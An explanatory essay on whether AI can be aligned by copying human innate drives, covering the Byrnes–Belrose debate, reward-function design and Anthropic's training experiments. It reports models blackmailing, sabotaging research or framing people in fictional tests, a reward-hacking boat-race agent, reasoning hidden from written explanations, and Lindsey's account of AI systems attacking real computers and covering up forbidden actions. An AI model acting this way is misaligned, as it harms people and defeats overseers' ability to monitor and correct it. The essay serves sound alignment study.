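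Belrose and Pope also write that for an AI, "we are the innate reward system". Belrose later explained that this only means developers adjust the network's connections directly. Belrose and Pope also emphasize how simple human innate drives are. Byrnes guesses that they expect developers to approximate those drives through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions become the reward. Byrnes objects that this reward approximates what adults prefer, not an innate drive. He thinks laughter, for example, starts from an odd rule about hormone levels and signals in the hypothalamus, while an adult's sense of humour takes years to learn. He accepts that training on adult preferences might work well, but then the evidence has to come from AI, and the human example adds little.

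### What full access gives a developer

*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* describes a "huge gap" between reading every number in a network and understanding the network, and argues that slow progress in closing it undermines the hope that comes from having access to those numbers. But Belrose's argument doesn't depend entirely on understanding, because a training algorithm can adjust the numbers even if no one knows what they mean. In a comment on Byrnes's reply, Belrose adds that developers can cut an AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself or return it to an earlier state.

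Byrnes points out that a person can have a secret desire for years without the brain erasing it. Belrose asks why anyone would expect the human reward system to erase secret desires. This is a good question, but it also applies to AI training, which weakens a hidden motive only if the motive lowers the AI's scores. The AI safety researcher Sam Marks agrees that developers have real advantages over parents, but he worries that if an AI scores higher by looking good to its evaluators than by being good, precise adjustments will make it better at looking good.

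Asking an AI to explain itself is also becoming less reliable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that more of the newest models' thinking happens outside their written reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers can still inspect the network's internal activity, and Lindsey's team now treats that work as urgent.

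### Writing the reward function

Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion and similar motives would take only hundreds of lines of pseudocode, but nobody knows what those lines are, so he doesn't see why their shortness should reassure anyone who wants to build such drives into an AI. Another reader, Kaj Sotala, suggested that simplicity could help, because researchers who can experiment on an AI and look inside it should need less trial and error to reproduce simple drives. That is plausible, but like the computer searches described earlier, it would require a test for compassion.

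Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, gives lying as an example of the difficulty. Penalising an AI for lying is in practice the same as penalising it for getting caught lying, because a reward function can respond only to the lies it detects. Byrnes says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what to reward, with the rest on how an agent can get more reward. He sees a similar imbalance in neuroscience, where researchers interested in AI study how the cortex learns from rewards and mostly ignore the circuits that produce them. He wants a new field that draws on both subjects, though he accepts that it might find no suitable reward function exists.

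A reader of that essay thought the same gap exists for language models. Developers now derive rewards from written principles that another model interprets, but most researchers study the few schemes already in use instead of comparing alternatives.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes would give an AI something like the human drives of sympathy and approval reward, but not the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights. Sympathy alone would be dangerous, since an AI that wanted only to increase people's pleasure might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval reward could restrain such an AI, because in humans it leads to pride in being honest and respecting other people's wishes. The AI would also have to direct its sympathy at the right things. It might be indifferent to humans if its test for what counts as a person were too narrow,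 or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears if the test were too broad.

Chen and Macosko think current AI has too few drives. In their view, today's models resemble the brain's learning subsystem, and developers add human feedback only after most of the learning is over. Evolution built many opposing drives that keep one another in check, so they suggest that the difficulty of aligning AI may come from "architectural under-specification". They mention an AI that learned to go round in circles collecting power-ups in a boat-racing game because this scored more than winning, a behaviour that a second objective might have prevented.

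However, people have many drives and still go wrong in similar ways. Chen and Macosko themselves attribute people's weakness for refined sugar and social media to old drives. Evolution balanced these drives for survival and reproduction, which doesn't necessarily make animals kind. Having several objectives that limit one another may well be safer than having one, but engineers would still have to choose the right ones.

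### Reading drives from brains

Researchers could try to recover a reward function from the brain instead of inventing one. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Marblestone and Zador, list this in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) among several ways neuroscience could make AI safer. They suggest combining artificial networks trained on particular tasks, inverse reinforcement learning (which infers rewards from behaviour) and evidence from evolutionary history.

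They propose reproducing selected features of the brain, such as the capacity for cooperation, rather than copying everything. People fight wars and favour their own families and political allies, and a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce these tendencies. Copying even an exemplary person would be risky, because the copy might develop differently if it received different inputs.

Nobody has yet recovered a human reward function. Since 2024, researchers have published the atlases of the human hypothalamus and basal ganglia described earlier, but a catalogue of cell types doesn't show what each type rewards. Byrnes said in 2025 that his hypothesis about social drives needed much more work, especially to collect data on how the relevant neurons connect. In February 2026, Chen and Macosko still described the steering subsystem as "largely unmapped". They doubt there is a shortcut, because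 each of the subsystem's thousands of cell types may need separate study.

### Naming a concept in words

Developers of language models may not need to copy the brain's solution. A language model learns to predict an enormous amount of human writing before developers start to shape its values, so by then it already has concepts of honesty and loyalty. Turner's addressing problem is much less serious here, because the word "honesty" activates the concept and a developer doesn't have to find where the model stores it. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution*, published in January 2026, relies on this. It explains in ordinary language which values the company wants its model Claude to have and why, and how to balance honesty with compassion when they conflict.

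But an AI can understand a value without acting on it, as sociopaths seem to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training a model to act on the values it understands. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Before this training, it misbehaved in 22 per cent of cases. The table shows how often it misbehaved after training on different examples. A token is a piece of text, on average about four characters long.

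| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| An AI resists similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

Training on the advice was the most efficient and led to the best overall behaviour on a broader set of tests, although in those examples the AI only talked to people and faced no temptation itself. Training on situations like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on the broader tests, so it mostly hid the problem. In the final rewrite of the advice, Claude revised each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Kutasov and colleagues think training on the advice works because the AI learns the reasons for acting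 well. That may be right, but the rewriting could have improved the answers in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

Three million tokens take up about 12 megabytes, nearly 50 times the 250 kilobytes estimated earlier for the innate reward function. The comparison exaggerates how much the developers had to specify, since Claude wrote the examples, guided by a far shorter constitution. Still, that short text was enough only because the model already understood it, much as "Play Happy Birthday" is enough for a pianist who knows the tune. The experiment shows what language can do for a learner that already has human concepts, but it provides no evidence that a few simple rewards would do the same for a learner without them.

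### How far the training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably. Few of these related to blackmail, yet training on a large set of them cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In a related experiment, the benefits of the documents persisted through further training with rewards.

The values seem to belong partly to a character called Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had another name. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and so did the later Claude Opus 4.5. A child who learns that honesty is good doesn't usually have to learn separately that the rule still applies when they are called by another name.

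OpenAI had less success with training on documents. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. These results may be compatible with Anthropic's. The reward training that followed Anthropic's documents was meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training may not have reinforced what the documents taught.

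In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement about training in general doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, in which the most obvious method also failed to generalise. Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training can affect behaviour in very different situations, but Lindsey's statement suggests that developers can't yet count on this. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Belrose and Pope are right that developers have tools no parent has, but those tools don't yet produce values as dependable as the pair's argument implies.

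### No body, no childhood, no equals

Human drives work in a body that feels touch and sees faces, and during a long childhood among other people. An AI would have none of this unless engineers supplied a substitute. A reader of Byrnes's 2023 reply argued that the genes behind social behaviour may contain little information, but evolved to work in ordinary human surroundings. With a different upbringing, the same drives could attach to the wrong things, as when a chick imprints on a box.

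People also grow up among others about as capable as themselves. Marks suspects this is one reason they come to value cooperation. If so, the lesson might not transfer to AIs, because those that deal mostly with other AIs might learn to care about each other instead of people.

In his 2026 notes, Byrnes argues both for and against a related worry, that the drive behind shame might not restrain an AI far more capable than people. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but such an AI might be certain that nobody could catch it. On the other hand, people also care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom will expose them. Byrnes adds that Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, had great power for 30 years and stayed fairly humble. One politician is weak evidence, especially as Byrnes concedes that Lee's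 power wasn't absolute. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether the problem is real.

Today's language models avoid part of this difficulty by learning from the writing of people who did have bodies, childhoods and equals. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes says these models behave as if they had something like approval reward. He thinks optimists expect future AI to keep this quality, while pessimists expect it to pursue its goals without caring what anyone thinks.

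Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to learn in a more brain-like way. A language model imitates people because its first training consists of predicting their words. A person imitates others only when it seems worthwhile, so an AI built like a brain would need the right rewards before it picked up human habits. It would also keep changing its connections as it worked, and Byrnes argues that earlier safety tests might no longer apply. Belrose replies that developers could include this kind of learning in their tests. Sotala adds that someone who had studied a person closely for a year wouldn't have to start again after that person read a newspaper. Byrnes agrees about the newspaper but worries more about how values might change over several years of work in unfamiliar fields.

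An AI might not need human-like values to be safe. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares AI motives with image-recognition systems, which make mistakes that no person would make, though many are reliable enough to use. Carlsmith thinks a mix of strange drives might similarly produce acceptable behaviour, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such drives to stop a smarter-than-human AI from seeking power over people. Engineers might have no chance to correct an AI that had already taken control, as they can correct a system that misreads a photograph.
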